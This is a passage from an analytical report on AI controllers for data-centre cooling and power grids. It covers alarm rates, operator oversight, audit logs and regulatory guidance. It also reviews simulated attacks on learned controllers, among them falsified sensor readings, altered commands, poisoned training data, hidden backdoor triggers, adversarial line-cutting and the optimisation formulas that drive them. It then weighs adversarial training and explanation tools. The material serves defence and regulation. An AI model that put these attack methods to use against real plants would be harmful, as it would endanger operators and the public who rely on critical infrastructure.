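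- Checks in a year: 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120
- False alarms: 1% of 105,120, or about 1,050
- Real faults caught: 95% of 4, or 3.8
- Share of alarms that are real: 3.8 ÷ (1,050 + 3.8), or about 0.4%

A monitor that is right 99% of the time in normal conditions would give operators nearly three false alarms a day and a real one about every three months, so they would probably learn to ignore it. For even half of its alarms to be real, it could raise a false one only about once every 28,000 checks.

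CIGRE's working group discussed the hope that AI will relieve overloaded control rooms. That will depend heavily on the false-alarm rate. Explaining each alarm could help operators dismiss the false ones faster, but with about 1,050 false alarms a year, reducing their number would help more than improving the explanations.

### Manual skill

CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand and may miss safety information that the AI has also missed. Some may also misread its outputs.

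Most of this risk comes from automation, whether or not the controller is readable, because operators lose practice when a controller does the work. An opaque controller may add to the risk, since staff can learn something about a plant by reading the rules that run it but not much from a network's weights.

The problem also grows as a controller gets better. If a controller hands the plant back to its staff once every 2,000 hours, or about four times a year, each of five shift crews would take over less than once a year. The handback is also likely to come in conditions too difficult for the controller. CISA advises keeping people involved in decisions partly to preserve their training for emergencies. A plant could also schedule regular periods of manual control, which would lose some of the energy savings but give crews practice on ordinary days.

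CISA lists manual control as one way a plant can recover when its AI fails. A safety plan that depends on manual control should include evidence that current staff can still run the plant manually.

### Records that cannot be reconstructed

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported that outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI. One expert said that most utilities would not be able to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's estimate, and it covers AI in utilities generally, which is mainly used for forecasting and maintenance.

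The complaint combines a lack of records of what the system read and did with a lack of explanation for why it did it. A utility can log the inputs and outputs of a neural network as easily as those of a written rule, so the network's opacity does not explain missing logs. If a utility bought an explanation tool before it had reliable logs, it would be trying to explain decisions whose inputs it no longer had.

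An article in Utility Dive describes a hypothetical monitoring system that flags 10,000 network events a day and an AI security tool that passes 500 of them to staff. According to the article, most utilities could not show, under the grid security standard CIP-015-1, that the tool was right to dismiss the other 9,500.

An auditor could partly check the dismissed events by sampling. If the tool was right about all of 300 dismissed events picked at random, the auditor could be about 95% confident that it was wrong about fewer than 1% of them overall. But 1% of 9,500 is 95 events a day, and a serious intrusion may produce only a few. To find those, the auditor would need either a far larger sample or some way to see what kinds of event the tool tends to dismiss. The need to see this is a stronger argument for explanation than a general appeal to transparency, because performance figures reveal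 little about it.

CISA notes that regulations may require a robust audit trail of AI decisions even when one is hard to produce. It adds that current international AI standards are mostly written for ordinary IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards required of industrial plants. An operator may therefore have to document a decision without an agreed standard for what to record.

Who or what made a change can also be unclear. Companies give AI tools their own user accounts, and in June 2026 the security firm Netwrix found that about three-quarters of organisations did not fully oversee these accounts' activity, Utility Dive reported. Companies that used AI widely had a data-breach rate of 43% over the previous year, against 11% for other companies. This is poor evidence that AI caused the breaches, because heavy users may be larger, hold more valuable data or be better at noticing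 intrusions. The survey was also not about industrial controllers, but it does support CISA's narrower advice to give each AI system a distinct identity in the logs.

### People in the loop and data out of the plant

CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. It recommends particular caution with systems that directly influence control, since problems can grow before anyone notices them.

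This advice conflicts with the reason for automating cooling control. A learned controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and an operator who spent two minutes checking each one would need nearly ten hours. Google's operators asked for an autonomous system because carrying out the controller's recommendations themselves took too much effort. On a power grid, some actions must happen within seconds, which is too fast for a person to approve each one.

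Human approval may not be much of a safeguard either. An operator who sees a proposed setpoint without a reason can compare it with experience, but a learned controller's best actions may be the ones that look strange. ERCOT observes that power-system experts hesitate to trust recommendations from models they do not understand, especially where reliability is crucial. Hesitant operators would reject some good actions along with some dangerous ones. If they approved everything instead, their review would mostly add delay.

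CISA offers a more practical form of human oversight for systems that change control logic, in which people step in when the system crosses a safety threshold, when another sensor's reading conflicts with it, or when the plant changes state. An operator might then review three or four decisions a day and have time to think about each. The thresholds would determine which decisions the operator sees, so engineers would have to choose and test them as carefully as they do the controller.

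CISA's network advice is also easier to follow when AI makes forecasts than when it controls equipment. The agency prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the plant's network. Where data must go to a business network, CISA recommends one-way transfers and a monitored holding area. An intruder who broke into an AI provider's servers could then read the exported data but would have no permanent route back to the plant's pumps.

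CISA's preference suits a model that predicts maintenance or the next day's demand, but a controller has to send commands back to the plant, as Google's 2018 system did from the cloud. To follow the preference strictly, an operator would have to enter those commands by hand or run the controller inside the plant. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their products can work on site without a constant internet connection. A controller that retrains every day on site would need computing equipment and probably specialist staff at each plant, which smaller operators may not be able to afford.

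Cutting the return route would not stop someone from falsifying a sensor inside the plant, nor would it protect the data that leave it. CISA warns that a central store of operating data could help attackers plan a more targeted physical effect, and that a model may retain information from readings that would otherwise be short-lived.

A readable controller can be less secure. CISA counts logic diagrams, operating sequences and safety information among the data that attackers value most, and a readable controller contains some of this information. Someone who stole the invented plant's written table could see that changing a 30°C reading to 20°C cuts the chiller's output by 18 percentage points. If the controller were a neural network, they would have to run it to learn this, which is easy with two inputs but takes more work with 50. An operator should protect both kinds of controller and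 not treat the network's opacity as a defence.

### Readable models or documented performance

US agencies have not clearly chosen between requiring models that people can read and accepting any controller with a good enough record of safe performance. CISA encourages operators to explore interpretable models where possible. In New York, the commission will judge utilities' procedures against common AI governance frameworks, which allows either approach.

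Sheh and Stanley's concept note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (April 2026) sets out plans by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for more detailed guidance. It lists deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation as needs of critical infrastructure. Its examples include diagnostic assistants that give traceable reasons, systems that predict grid stability with verifiable performance guarantees, and a plant monitor that watches for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it.

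A controller can meet one of these three needs (explainability, determinism and graceful degradation) without meeting the others. A neural network with fixed weights is opaque but deterministic, because the same inputs always give the same output. A readable program that sometimes picks an action at random is explainable without being deterministic. Graceful degradation depends on what happens when part of the system fails, which engineers can test without reading the model.

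The case for requiring readable models is strongest for rare events, which a field trial can easily miss. With a readable model, an engineer can read the rule for 80% load and 30°C before the plant reaches those conditions. When the controller is changed, the engineer can also read the part that changed, whereas the existing performance record covers the previous version. Someone legally responsible for a plant also has reason to want more than a supplier's assurance that the controller has worked so far.

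A readable rule can still be wrong. The Sequence of Operations in the Trane trial was readable, but it used more energy than the learned controller and sometimes broke the same sensor limits. Regulators would also have to define readability. Four rules are easy to follow, but 10,000 interacting rules may be harder to check than a small network with good tests. A strict readability requirement could keep plants running old, inefficient rules just because people can read them.

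A different weakness of performance standards is that the operator or supplier usually decides what to measure. The published cooling trials, for example, leave out handback counts, so a regulator who accepted similar records would learn much about electricity costs but little about how often the controller had problems.

Explanation tools leave the learned controller in place and add an account of its behaviour. ERCOT presents them as a way to make models easier to understand without losing accuracy. CISA is more cautious, describing them as designed to help developers understand a model and considering it an open question whether they would be adequate for OT. A tool applied after training preserves accuracy because it does not change the model. It is harder to produce an account that is true to the model and that an operator can use within the few minutes before the water gets too warm.

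Documented performance seems sufficient where mistakes are frequent enough to count and minor enough to recover from. An hourly demand forecast produces 8,760 errors a year for a regulator to examine, and a utility can cover most of them by buying power. A controller that reconnects lines after a major failure may make its most important decision only once in several years, so its record will be nearly empty. The regulator then has much better reason to insist on rules that engineers can read, or on limits they can check independently of the model.

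In both cases the regulator needs logs and a count of how often people or safeguards overrule the system. New York's twice-yearly reports could include those counts, which would give the commission some of the incident data that the agencies' guidance lacks. Utilities could start recording overrides before anyone decides how readable a model has to be.

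## Simulated attacks on learned controllers

The field-trial reports mention no deliberate attacks, so most of the evidence about attacks on learned controllers comes from simulators. Researchers have falsified sensor readings, cut lines on simulated grids and planted hidden triggers in trained policies. Their results show how much damage an attacker could do with a given kind of access, but are much weaker evidence about how likely anyone is to get that access.

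On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across sectors (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). It added that these attackers had exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So more people may be able to break into a plant's network, but they would not necessarily know how to fool its controller.

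### Ways to interfere with a controller

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) divides attacks on learned models into poisoning, which happens during training, and evasion, which changes the inputs of a trained model. An observation attack is evasion aimed at a controller. The attacker falsifies what the controller senses, and the controller follows its usual rule and chooses a harmful action.

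An attacker could also alter the command on its way to the equipment instead of the readings. If the controller is still learning, this can corrupt the policy too, because the training data pair each result with an action the equipment never took. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers attackers who know nothing about the controller's algorithm and work only from a record of its training. A controller that retrains every day, like the one in the Trane trial, would give such an attacker a new opportunity each day.

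A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input pattern that makes a policy misbehave, although the policy otherwise works normally. *PNAct* (2025) describes how a buyer could get a policy with a backdoor by paying another company to train it or by downloading a trained policy from a third party. A compromised vendor link is a similar risk after installation, because whoever controls the supplier's updates can replace the controller.

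The table applies each attack to the invented cooling plant at 80% load and 30°C, when the chiller should run at 76%.

| Attack | Example | Could an engineer find it by reading the controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified observation | The load reading shows 50% | No, the rule is working as written |
| Altered action | A command for 76% reaches the chiller as 50% | No, the controller sent the right command |
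| Poisoned training data | False records teach the controller that 50% is enough | Yes, the wrong value is in the rule |
| Hidden trigger | Output drops to zero at one unusual pair of readings | Yes, if the whole rule is short enough to read |
| Compromised vendor link | An update installs a different rule | Yes, if someone reads every update |

### The search for the most harmful small change

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, write the observation attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a falsification δ to make this distance as large as possible:

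D(π(s + δ), π(s)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here s is the true readings, π is the policy, and D measures how far the action moves from the one the controller would otherwise have taken. The limit ε keeps the falsification small enough to go unnoticed.

The largest change in the action is not always the most harmful. A chiller running at 100% wastes electricity but keeps the servers cool. In a second version of the problem, the attacker instead picks a bad condition, such as an overloaded power line, and chooses falsifications that bring the system as close to it as possible:

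minimise Σ d(sₜ, s\*), where aₜ = π(sₜ + δₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The controller acts on the false readings sₜ + δₜ, but the physical system f continues from its true state sₜ. Planning several steps ahead requires a model of that system, so Chen and colleagues tested only a one-step version.

Suppose a readable controller interpolates smoothly between the four entries in the invented plant's table. The load is 80%, it is 30°C outdoors, and an attacker can falsify the load by up to 5 percentage points and the temperature by up to 1°C. The attacker does the most harm by reporting 75% and 29°C, which lowers the chiller's output from 76% to 70%. An engineer can work this out on paper. A neural network could match all four entries and still lower the output to 45% at 75% load and 29°C, and the engineer would learn this only by testing values close to those.

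In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can calculate whether to raise or lower each reading. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker has to estimate this from the controller's behaviour. Engineers can test a controller by running either attack in a simulator. Any dangerous response they find is real, at least in that simulator, but if they find none, a better search might still find one.

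### How much harm small falsifications do

Chen and colleagues ran black-box attacks on learned controllers in three simulated tasks. Two tasks were voltage regulation, one on a toy six-node grid and the other on a standard 39-node test grid with real-world data. The third was topology control, from the Learning to Run a Power Network competition series. The attacker could falsify the readings by about 5% and needed less than half a second to find each falsification.

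The experiments on the voltage tasks compared two RL agents, named PPO and A2C after their training algorithms, with an MPC controller that used a simplified model of the grid. The scores below are average rewards over 200 test samples, and more negative scores are worse.

| Grid and controller | No attack | Random noise | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nodes, MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
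| 6 nodes, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 nodes, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 nodes, MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 nodes, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 nodes, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

On both grids, the targeted attack hurt both RL agents far more than it hurt MPC. Scores varied a lot between samples, however, and PPO did better with random noise than without it on the larger grid. In one example, false readings led the PPO agent to charge a battery at peak demand, and a line was overloaded for more than eight hours of a simulated day.

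This is one of the few experiments to attack a readable controller and opaque ones in the same way. It is still a poor test of the effect of readability, because MPC also has an explicit model of the grid and explicit limits, which the RL agents lack. Any of these differences could explain the result.

In the topology task, the attack cut the agent's average reward by 79% and its survival from about 18 steps to 5. An agent that lasts only 18 steps without an attack is weak, so this result is little evidence of how better agents would fare under attack.

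Later work has found that small falsifications sometimes have very little effect. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a topology agent on a 14-node grid in 35 runs of up to four simulated weeks. When an attacker falsified the readings by up to 10% at every step, the agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time. It did about as well under most levels of random sensor faults.

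A third attacker, which used RL to learn when and how to attack, cut reward and survival to below 30% of normal. It changed about 53 of the agent's actions per thousand steps, while the attacker that falsified every reading changed fewer than two. Good timing probably explains part of the difference, but the learned attacker could also replace a reading with zero or a very large number, which a simple plausibility check might catch.

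The agent sometimes recovered. After one disruption, the grid took about 20 steps, or 100 minutes, to return to the state it would have had without the attack. After another, it took about 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours. Tjhay and colleagues also mapped which readings were vulnerable, and found that line flows and the load at one substation were especially so. A grid operator could use such a map to decide where to install a second sensor.

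Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, let a white-box attacker falsify an agent's voltage readings over what works out to 1,200 simulated hours. The attacker could shift each reading by up to 0.1, where a normal reading is about 1. A shift of 0.1 is large, since US utilities usually try to keep voltage within about 5% of nominal. Voltage violations rose from 650 without an attack to 3,000 under a simple one-step attack and 5,437 under a 20-step search.

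The agent's reward was slightly worse under the one-step attack (−23.3) than under the 20-step search (−20.0), although the search caused far more violations. This is possible because the reward includes energy losses and equipment switching as well as violations. Tests of a controller should therefore count violations directly, since judging these two attacks by reward alone would make the less dangerous one look worse.

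Staying hidden limited the damage from simulated attacks on one building controller. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes attacks on an agent that used 31 inputs to charge and discharge a building's battery, in a simulator built from real Californian data. Without an attack, the agent reduced the building's electricity consumption to 88% of its level with no such controller. White-box attacks that changed about 99% of the agent's actions raised this only to 91–93%, because most of the changes were small.

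An attack that pushed the agent towards the worst possible action at every step raised consumption to 327%, but it shifted temperature readings by several degrees each time, which anyone looking at them would notice. When Broda-Milian and colleagues limited the attacker to changing each reading by at most 3% of its range, consumption rose by 8.5 to 10.4 percentage points for agents that could choose any charging rate. This increase wiped out most of the saving but would not endanger the building.

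For an agent limited to 20 fixed charging rates, the same attack added only 2.5 points. Without an attack, this agent performed about as well as the best of the other agents. A small falsification probably often fails to move it from one fixed rate to the next. Limiting the agent to fixed rates therefore sacrifices little performance, and the protection doesn't require anyone to be able to interpret the network.

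Keeping the network's parameters secret helps less. Broda-Milian and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only a record of the agent's inputs and actions. The attacker used this record to train an imitation of the agent, then used the imitation to plan false readings. Shifting readings by about 6% of their range was enough to cancel the savings of one flexible agent, and about 13% was enough for the agent with fixed rates. Both shifts are well above the 3% at which the white-box attack was hard to detect.

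### Cut lines and adversarial training

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known attack on competition-winning grid agents. The researchers trained an adversary to disconnect power lines. It could cut one line every 50 steps, from about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers excluded any line whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. The agents received accurate data about the damaged grid and had to keep it running.

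Two of these agents had each won a 2020 competition. On a grid with 36 substations, the first lasted an average of 738 five-minute steps without attacks, 55 against an adversary that cut lines at random, and 35 against the learned adversary. The second normally completed all 864 steps, or three days. It lasted 104 steps with random cuts and 7 steps, or about 35 minutes, against the learned adversary.

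Random cuts caused most of the damage to both agents, so the attacker's skill explains only part of the result. Pan and colleagues did not test a human operator or a rule-based controller on the same grid, so it is unclear how many of these blackouts were avoidable.

An adversary trained against one agent also worked against others. One trained to beat the first winner cut the third-place agent's survival from 451 steps to 98, without access to that agent's parameters. The winner itself fell from 790 steps to 18 in this comparison, so a utility choosing between the two by competition score would have picked the one more vulnerable to this adversary.

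Adversarial training uses attacks like these to improve the controller. The full problem is to find

max over θ of min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′)

where θ is the agent's policy, θ′ is the adversary's policy and J is the agent's reward. In other words, the agent should do as well as possible against the adversary that is worst for it. This is hard to solve, so Pan and colleagues kept one trained adversary fixed and continued training the first winner against it.

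| Lines cut by | Steps survived before adversarial training | Steps survived after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 738 | 864 |
| Random adversary | 65 | 308 |
| Learned adversary | 46 | 333 |

Adversarial training also improved the agent's performance when nobody attacked it, perhaps because practice on a damaged grid helps with ordinary faults. But the agent still lasted only about 28 hours on average against the learned adversary, and a new adversary might find other weaknesses. An agent trained against random cuts survived 24 steps against the learned adversary, fewer than the 46 steps survived by an agent with no adversarial training, although each figure comes from only three trained models.

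Broda-Milian and colleagues had less encouraging results with the building battery, where they trained an agent against an adversary that learned how to falsify readings. The training nearly removed that adversary's effect and reduced the harm from other attacks, but the agent used more electricity than an ordinary agent, both in normal operation and under the same weaker attacks. They advise against this training for a home battery, but think it could be sensible for a large energy store whose failure would affect the grid.

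Chung and Zhang tried to limit this drawback by introducing attacks gradually. Their agent trained without attacks for the first 1,000 of 9,000 episodes, then received falsified readings with a probability of one half. They report that it kept voltages stable and operation efficient under attack. Like the researchers in the other studies, they could only test attacks they had thought of.

Controllers that do not use learning can also cope with attacks. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that uses explicit optimisation and simulates the next few steps before acting. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios (91%) in a 2026 competition that included attacks. This result is not directly comparable with the 2021 figures because the competition used a different network and attack.

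That controller sometimes withholds lines to keep more options for later. This reduces redundancy, and the paper warns that an attacker who can choose other targets could exploit the loss. Because the design is readable, engineers may notice such a weakness before an attacker does, but an attacker with a copy of the design could also find it.

### Readable controllers under attack

If an attacker lowers the invented plant's load reading from 80% to a false 50% on a 30°C day, the chiller's output falls from 76% to 50%. The result is the same whether the controller is the engineer's table or a neural network with the same four values.

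The harm from an observation attack depends on which action the policy takes for each set of readings, not on how the policy is written. If engineers could rewrite a network as readable rules with identical outputs, every falsification that worked on the network would also work on the rules. Engineers who looked for dangerous jumps in the output would, however, find and remove them more easily in the rules.

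Simulations of building controls confirm that readable controllers are vulnerable. *Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks* (Ge, Norouzi and colleagues, 2023) compared model predictive control (MPC) with a conventional proportional-integral (PI) controller in a simulated five-room building in winter. The attacker could falsify one room's temperature reading by up to 5 degrees and tried to make the heat pump work as hard as possible.

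Under MPC, energy use in the three rooms with published figures rose by about 23%, and the heat pump's estimated life fell from 15 years to 13.2. Ge and colleagues attribute the shorter life to three months of attack. But if wear is proportional to energy use, three months at 23% above normal would shorten the pump's life by only about three weeks, so the estimate better fits a continuous attack.

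The attack hardly changed the PI controller's energy use, but it made the controller operate a valve in one room 980 times instead of 33. MPC protected the valves because it could adjust them only once every five minutes. It also kept room temperatures closer to their setpoints during the attack than the PI controller did on a normal day. Which controller is safer therefore depends on whether the owner is most worried about the heat pump, the valves or the occupants.

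Ordinary fault detection may not catch such an attack. *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (2023) describes an attack in which false readings passed a building's fault-detection rules while making its power use deviate from the grid's request. A controller that planned for the worst case within set bounds cut the resulting error by more than 60%.

*Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tested a similar defence on a simulated building with a single chiller. Standard model predictive control followed its power target perfectly without an attack but strayed far from it when fed false readings. The paper's version had an error at least 25% smaller than that of an earlier attack-resistant design. Both defences change how the controller handles uncertain readings, but neither makes the controller easier to interpret.

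An attacker may be able to overheat a data centre without touching its controls. In *Heat Behind the Meter*, Shao, Islam and Ren studied a small data centre shared by several companies. The operator estimates each company's heat from its power meter, so a malicious tenant can use batteries in its servers to produce more heat than the meter indicates. In year-long simulations of an 8 kW site, a tenant renting 10% of the capacity caused thermal emergencies for more than 3% of the year, or about 11 days. Only the attacker used a learned policy, to decide when to attack. Shao and colleagues say operators can detect and stop this fairly easily, for example by measuring airflow and the temperature of the air leaving each server.

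None of these cooling studies attacked a neural network. They show that cooling plants are vulnerable with or without one, but not whether a controller like those at Google or Trane would withstand attacks better or worse than MPC.

### What opacity adds

An opaque controller's response to small input changes is harder to predict. With the interpolated table, an engineer can calculate the largest error that any small falsification will cause. With a network that has 50 inputs, the engineer usually has to search for that error. The competition agents show that good performance in normal conditions does not guarantee that the error will be small.

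Hidden triggers are a stronger reason to make controllers readable, because an attacker can design a controller that contains one and still passes tests. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), the attacker's policy performs nearly as well as one without a backdoor until a small disturbance to the system activates the backdoor. The attacker designs the policy and the trigger together, using only a simulator.

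Suppose a trigger in a cooling controller requires readings from three particular sensors to fall within chosen bands, each covering 1% of the sensor's range. An attacker who knows the bands could activate it on the first try. If readings were independent and spread evenly, random tests would activate it once in a million tries on average, which is about nine and a half years of operation at one decision every five minutes.

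An engineer might spot a hidden trigger in a page of rules because it would have no good reason to be there, but among 10,000 interacting rules it could be almost as hard to find as in a neural network. Readability protects against hidden triggers only if someone is able to read the whole controller and actually does so.

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack made after training, in which the attacker edits the parameters of a clean policy so that it takes a chosen action when a trigger appears. An operator can detect this tampering by comparing the installed file with a trusted copy, which does not require understanding the network. But the comparison will not reveal a trigger that was already in the supplier's original.

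Most backdoor research uses simulated tasks and assumes the attacker can alter everything the policy observes. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a real attacker can often change only some of the inputs. It still demonstrated printed triggers on a physical TurtleBot3 robot, and they outperformed earlier methods. A cooling plant's sensors are very different from a robot's, but an attacker there would probably also control only a few readings.

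Opacity may also delay detection. If a network's ordinary decisions look strange, operators have less reason to investigate a harmful one, and an explanation tool may also mislead them. None of the experiments above included operators trying to diagnose an attack, so they do not show how long the delay would be.

Some detection methods do not use the controller. In the battery study, false readings from the 3% attack looked normal as a group, and 97.6% of the changes from one reading to the next were within the usual range. A statistical test on those changes still distinguished the attack from normal operation over a whole episode. However, the researchers could compare the false readings with the true ones, which a real operator would not have. The test also needed many readings, and an attacker might need only a few false ones during peak demand.

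### What the simulations leave out

In most of these simulations, the agent's action goes straight to the equipment. A real plant has more layers of protection. The Trane building management system could reject a command, low-level controllers would still hold their setpoints, and servers can slow down or shut themselves off before heat damages them. On a grid, protective relays disconnect overloaded equipment, and software cross-checks measurements to find bad data.

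The researchers usually account for bad-data checks by limiting the size of the falsification. Tjhay and colleagues, for example, set the limit at 10% because earlier work concluded that such checks cannot detect smaller changes. That conclusion may hold on one grid but not on another with more sensors. None of the grid studies tested its attack against a utility's actual detection system.

Tjhay and colleagues describe a control room in which the AI only recommends actions, and a human dispatcher can accept one, ask for more information or try an alternative. Their experiments also leave out the dispatcher and let the agent act alone. A dispatcher might have rejected some of the 53 changed actions per thousand steps, although one who saw the same false readings might have approved them.

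Many of the studies also let the attacker see every reading, change many of them at once, and, in white-box tests, read the network's parameters. An outsider would find this access much harder to get in a plant that follows the agencies' advice on network design. But a simulation can also underestimate the danger, since a real intruder could alter the operators' screens or silence alarms at the same time.

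Regulation may create demand for better tests. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but Tjhay and colleagues note that the Act does not specify how to measure robustness. They propose working with grid operators to set pass marks for certification. A useful test for a cooling controller would keep the plant's ordinary protections on, have trained operators monitor the plant, and repeat the attacks under the old rule-based control.

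## Explaining a trained controller after training

Logs let an auditor reproduce a neural network's action but don't show why the network produced it. Post-hoc explanation methods try to find the reason without changing the trained controller. They feed it many different inputs or examine its internal calculations, then present the results in a form engineers can read, such as a ranking of sensors by their influence on its output. Experiments on compressors, cooling plants, batteries and power grids suggest that these methods can help engineers work out what a controller responds to, but it is much less clear whether they help operators make better decisions.

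### Six questions about one action

Suppose a neural network runs the invented cooling plant and interpolates smoothly between the four entries in the plant's table. At 80% server load and 30°C, it sets the chiller to 76%. Engineers can ask six questions about that action, and each needs its own method.

| Method | Question | Answer for the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbation | What happens if one reading changes? | At 20°C, output falls to 58% |
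| Gradient sensitivity | How steeply does the output respond to a tiny change? | 1.8 points per °C, and about 0.9 per point of load |
| Shapley values | How much of the output does each reading account for? | Load accounts for 22 points and temperature for 14 |
| Counterfactual | What reading would have changed the action? | At 26.7°C, or at 73% load, output would have been 70% |
| Reward splitting | Which goals made this action better than another? | Less overheating outweighed the extra electricity |
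| Surrogate | What simple rule gives similar actions? | "Above 65% load and 25°C, run at 76%" |

Input perturbation is the simplest method. An engineer changes one reading, holds the others fixed and records the controller's new output. Luo and colleagues did much the same with the Trane models, changing only the number of chillers and observing the predicted energy use. The results are always accurate for the points tested, but the controller could behave quite differently between them.

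Gradient sensitivity is the absolute slope of the output with respect to each input sⱼ, |∂π/∂sⱼ|. Slopes depend on the inputs' units. Temperature seems to matter twice as much as load per unit, but in the table temperature varies by only 10 degrees while load varies by 30 points. Multiplying the slopes by those ranges gives 18 points for temperature and 26 for load. A slope can also be zero for an input that matters a great deal. If a heatwave had pushed the chiller to 100%, one more degree would not change the output, even though the heat caused the high output.

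A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change δ that would have led to a different action, for example:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to π(s + δ) ≤ 70%

Operators can act on a counterfactual. If a reading 3.3°C lower would have cut the output to 70%, they know how accurate the thermometer has to be. But there is usually more than one counterfactual. Readings of 75% load and 29°C would also give 70%, and which change is "smallest" depends on how many percentage points of load are treated as equal to one degree. Finding a counterfactual also takes almost the same calculation as finding an observation attack, so a plant should protect its counterfactual reports as carefully as its control logic.

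Reward splitting takes more preparation, because an engineer has to train a separate predictor for each term of the reward. Suppose the predicted penalties over the coming hours are 58 points for energy and 40 for overheating at 58% output, and 76 and 2 at 76% output. The higher output adds 18 points for energy but avoids 38 for overheating, so it is better by 20. Reward splitting is the only one of the six methods that explains an action by its expected results. The compressor, industrial cooling and battery controllers described below all learned from rewards with several terms, but none of the studies reports such a split. The Trane controller's predictions for each candidate action gave its engineers similar information without an extra method.

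A surrogate is a simple model, often a small decision tree, that engineers fit to the network's recorded inputs and actions. The network still runs the system and the surrogate only describes it, though some researchers replace the network with a tree. Researchers studying heating and cooling controllers have combined surrogates with Shapley values and counterfactuals, which seems sensible because the three methods answer largely different questions.

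### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs and the payout is the change in the controller's output. The value for input j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S of F that excludes j. f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their current values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

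For the invented plant, the baseline is the mildest case (50% load, 20°C and 40% output). The output has risen by 36 points from this baseline. The two inputs can be changed in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

- **Load first:** load adds 58 − 40 = 18, then temperature adds 76 − 58 = 18.
- **Temperature first:** temperature adds 50 − 40 = 10, then load adds 76 − 50 = 26.
- **Average:** load accounts for (18 + 26) ÷ 2 = 22 points, and temperature for (18 + 10) ÷ 2 = 14.

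The method assigns each input half of the 8 points that appear only when both are high. It does this by rule, so the equal split is not a finding about the plant.

The answer also depends on the baseline. If the engineer compares 76% with 56%, the average of the four table entries, only 20 points need explaining, of which 12 are attributed to load and 8 to temperature. The commonly used version of the method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), takes its baseline from a sample of background states. Two engineers who choose different samples can therefore get different explanations of the same action, even if both calculate correctly.

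With 50 inputs there are far too many subsets to check, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

Sometimes researchers can check an explanation against a known answer. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems* (2022) does this with power transfer distribution factors, which measure how much the flow on a line changes when a generator elsewhere injects more power. If the factor is 0.3, an extra 100 MW from the generator adds 30 MW to the line. In a model that has learned this relationship, the generator's Shapley value should be 0.3 times the difference between its output and its average output, so plotting the Shapley value against output should give a slope of 0.3. The paper derives the factors from SHAP values in this way. This is good evidence that SHAP can recover real physics from a trained model, but the model only predicted line flows, and a controller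 has no textbook slope to compare with.

### Compressors and a factory cooling plant

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to run three 30 kW compressors that supply air to a tool factory. They trained it in a simulator, with penalties for energy use, excess pressure and frequent switching, and tested it on demand recorded at the factory. On one representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller.

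In their perturbation test, Bezold and colleagues held the tank pressure at one of five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, then swept the demand forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At lower pressures, the network increased the air supply as forecast demand rose, in steps that resembled compressors switching on one at a time. Engineers know whether these curves should rise or fall, so the test checks the network's behavior against physics, although the researchers judged the curves by eye.

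Gradients and SHAP mostly gave the same ranking, with pressure as the most important input and the first demand forecast second. With a three-step forecast, they differed on one of the compressors. With pressure scaled to 1, SHAP gave 0.28 to that compressor's operating level and 0.27 to the first forecast, while gradients gave 0.08 and 0.32. This may be because the output jumps when a compressor switches on. The gradient can be close to zero on both sides of the jump, while a Shapley value includes the jump itself.

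SHAP also ranked a compressor level first for a network that had barely begun training. That ranking would have given an engineer good reason to suspect the network, which is one of the main things an explanation is for. Bezold and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in concluding that explanations are informative only once a policy is reasonably good.

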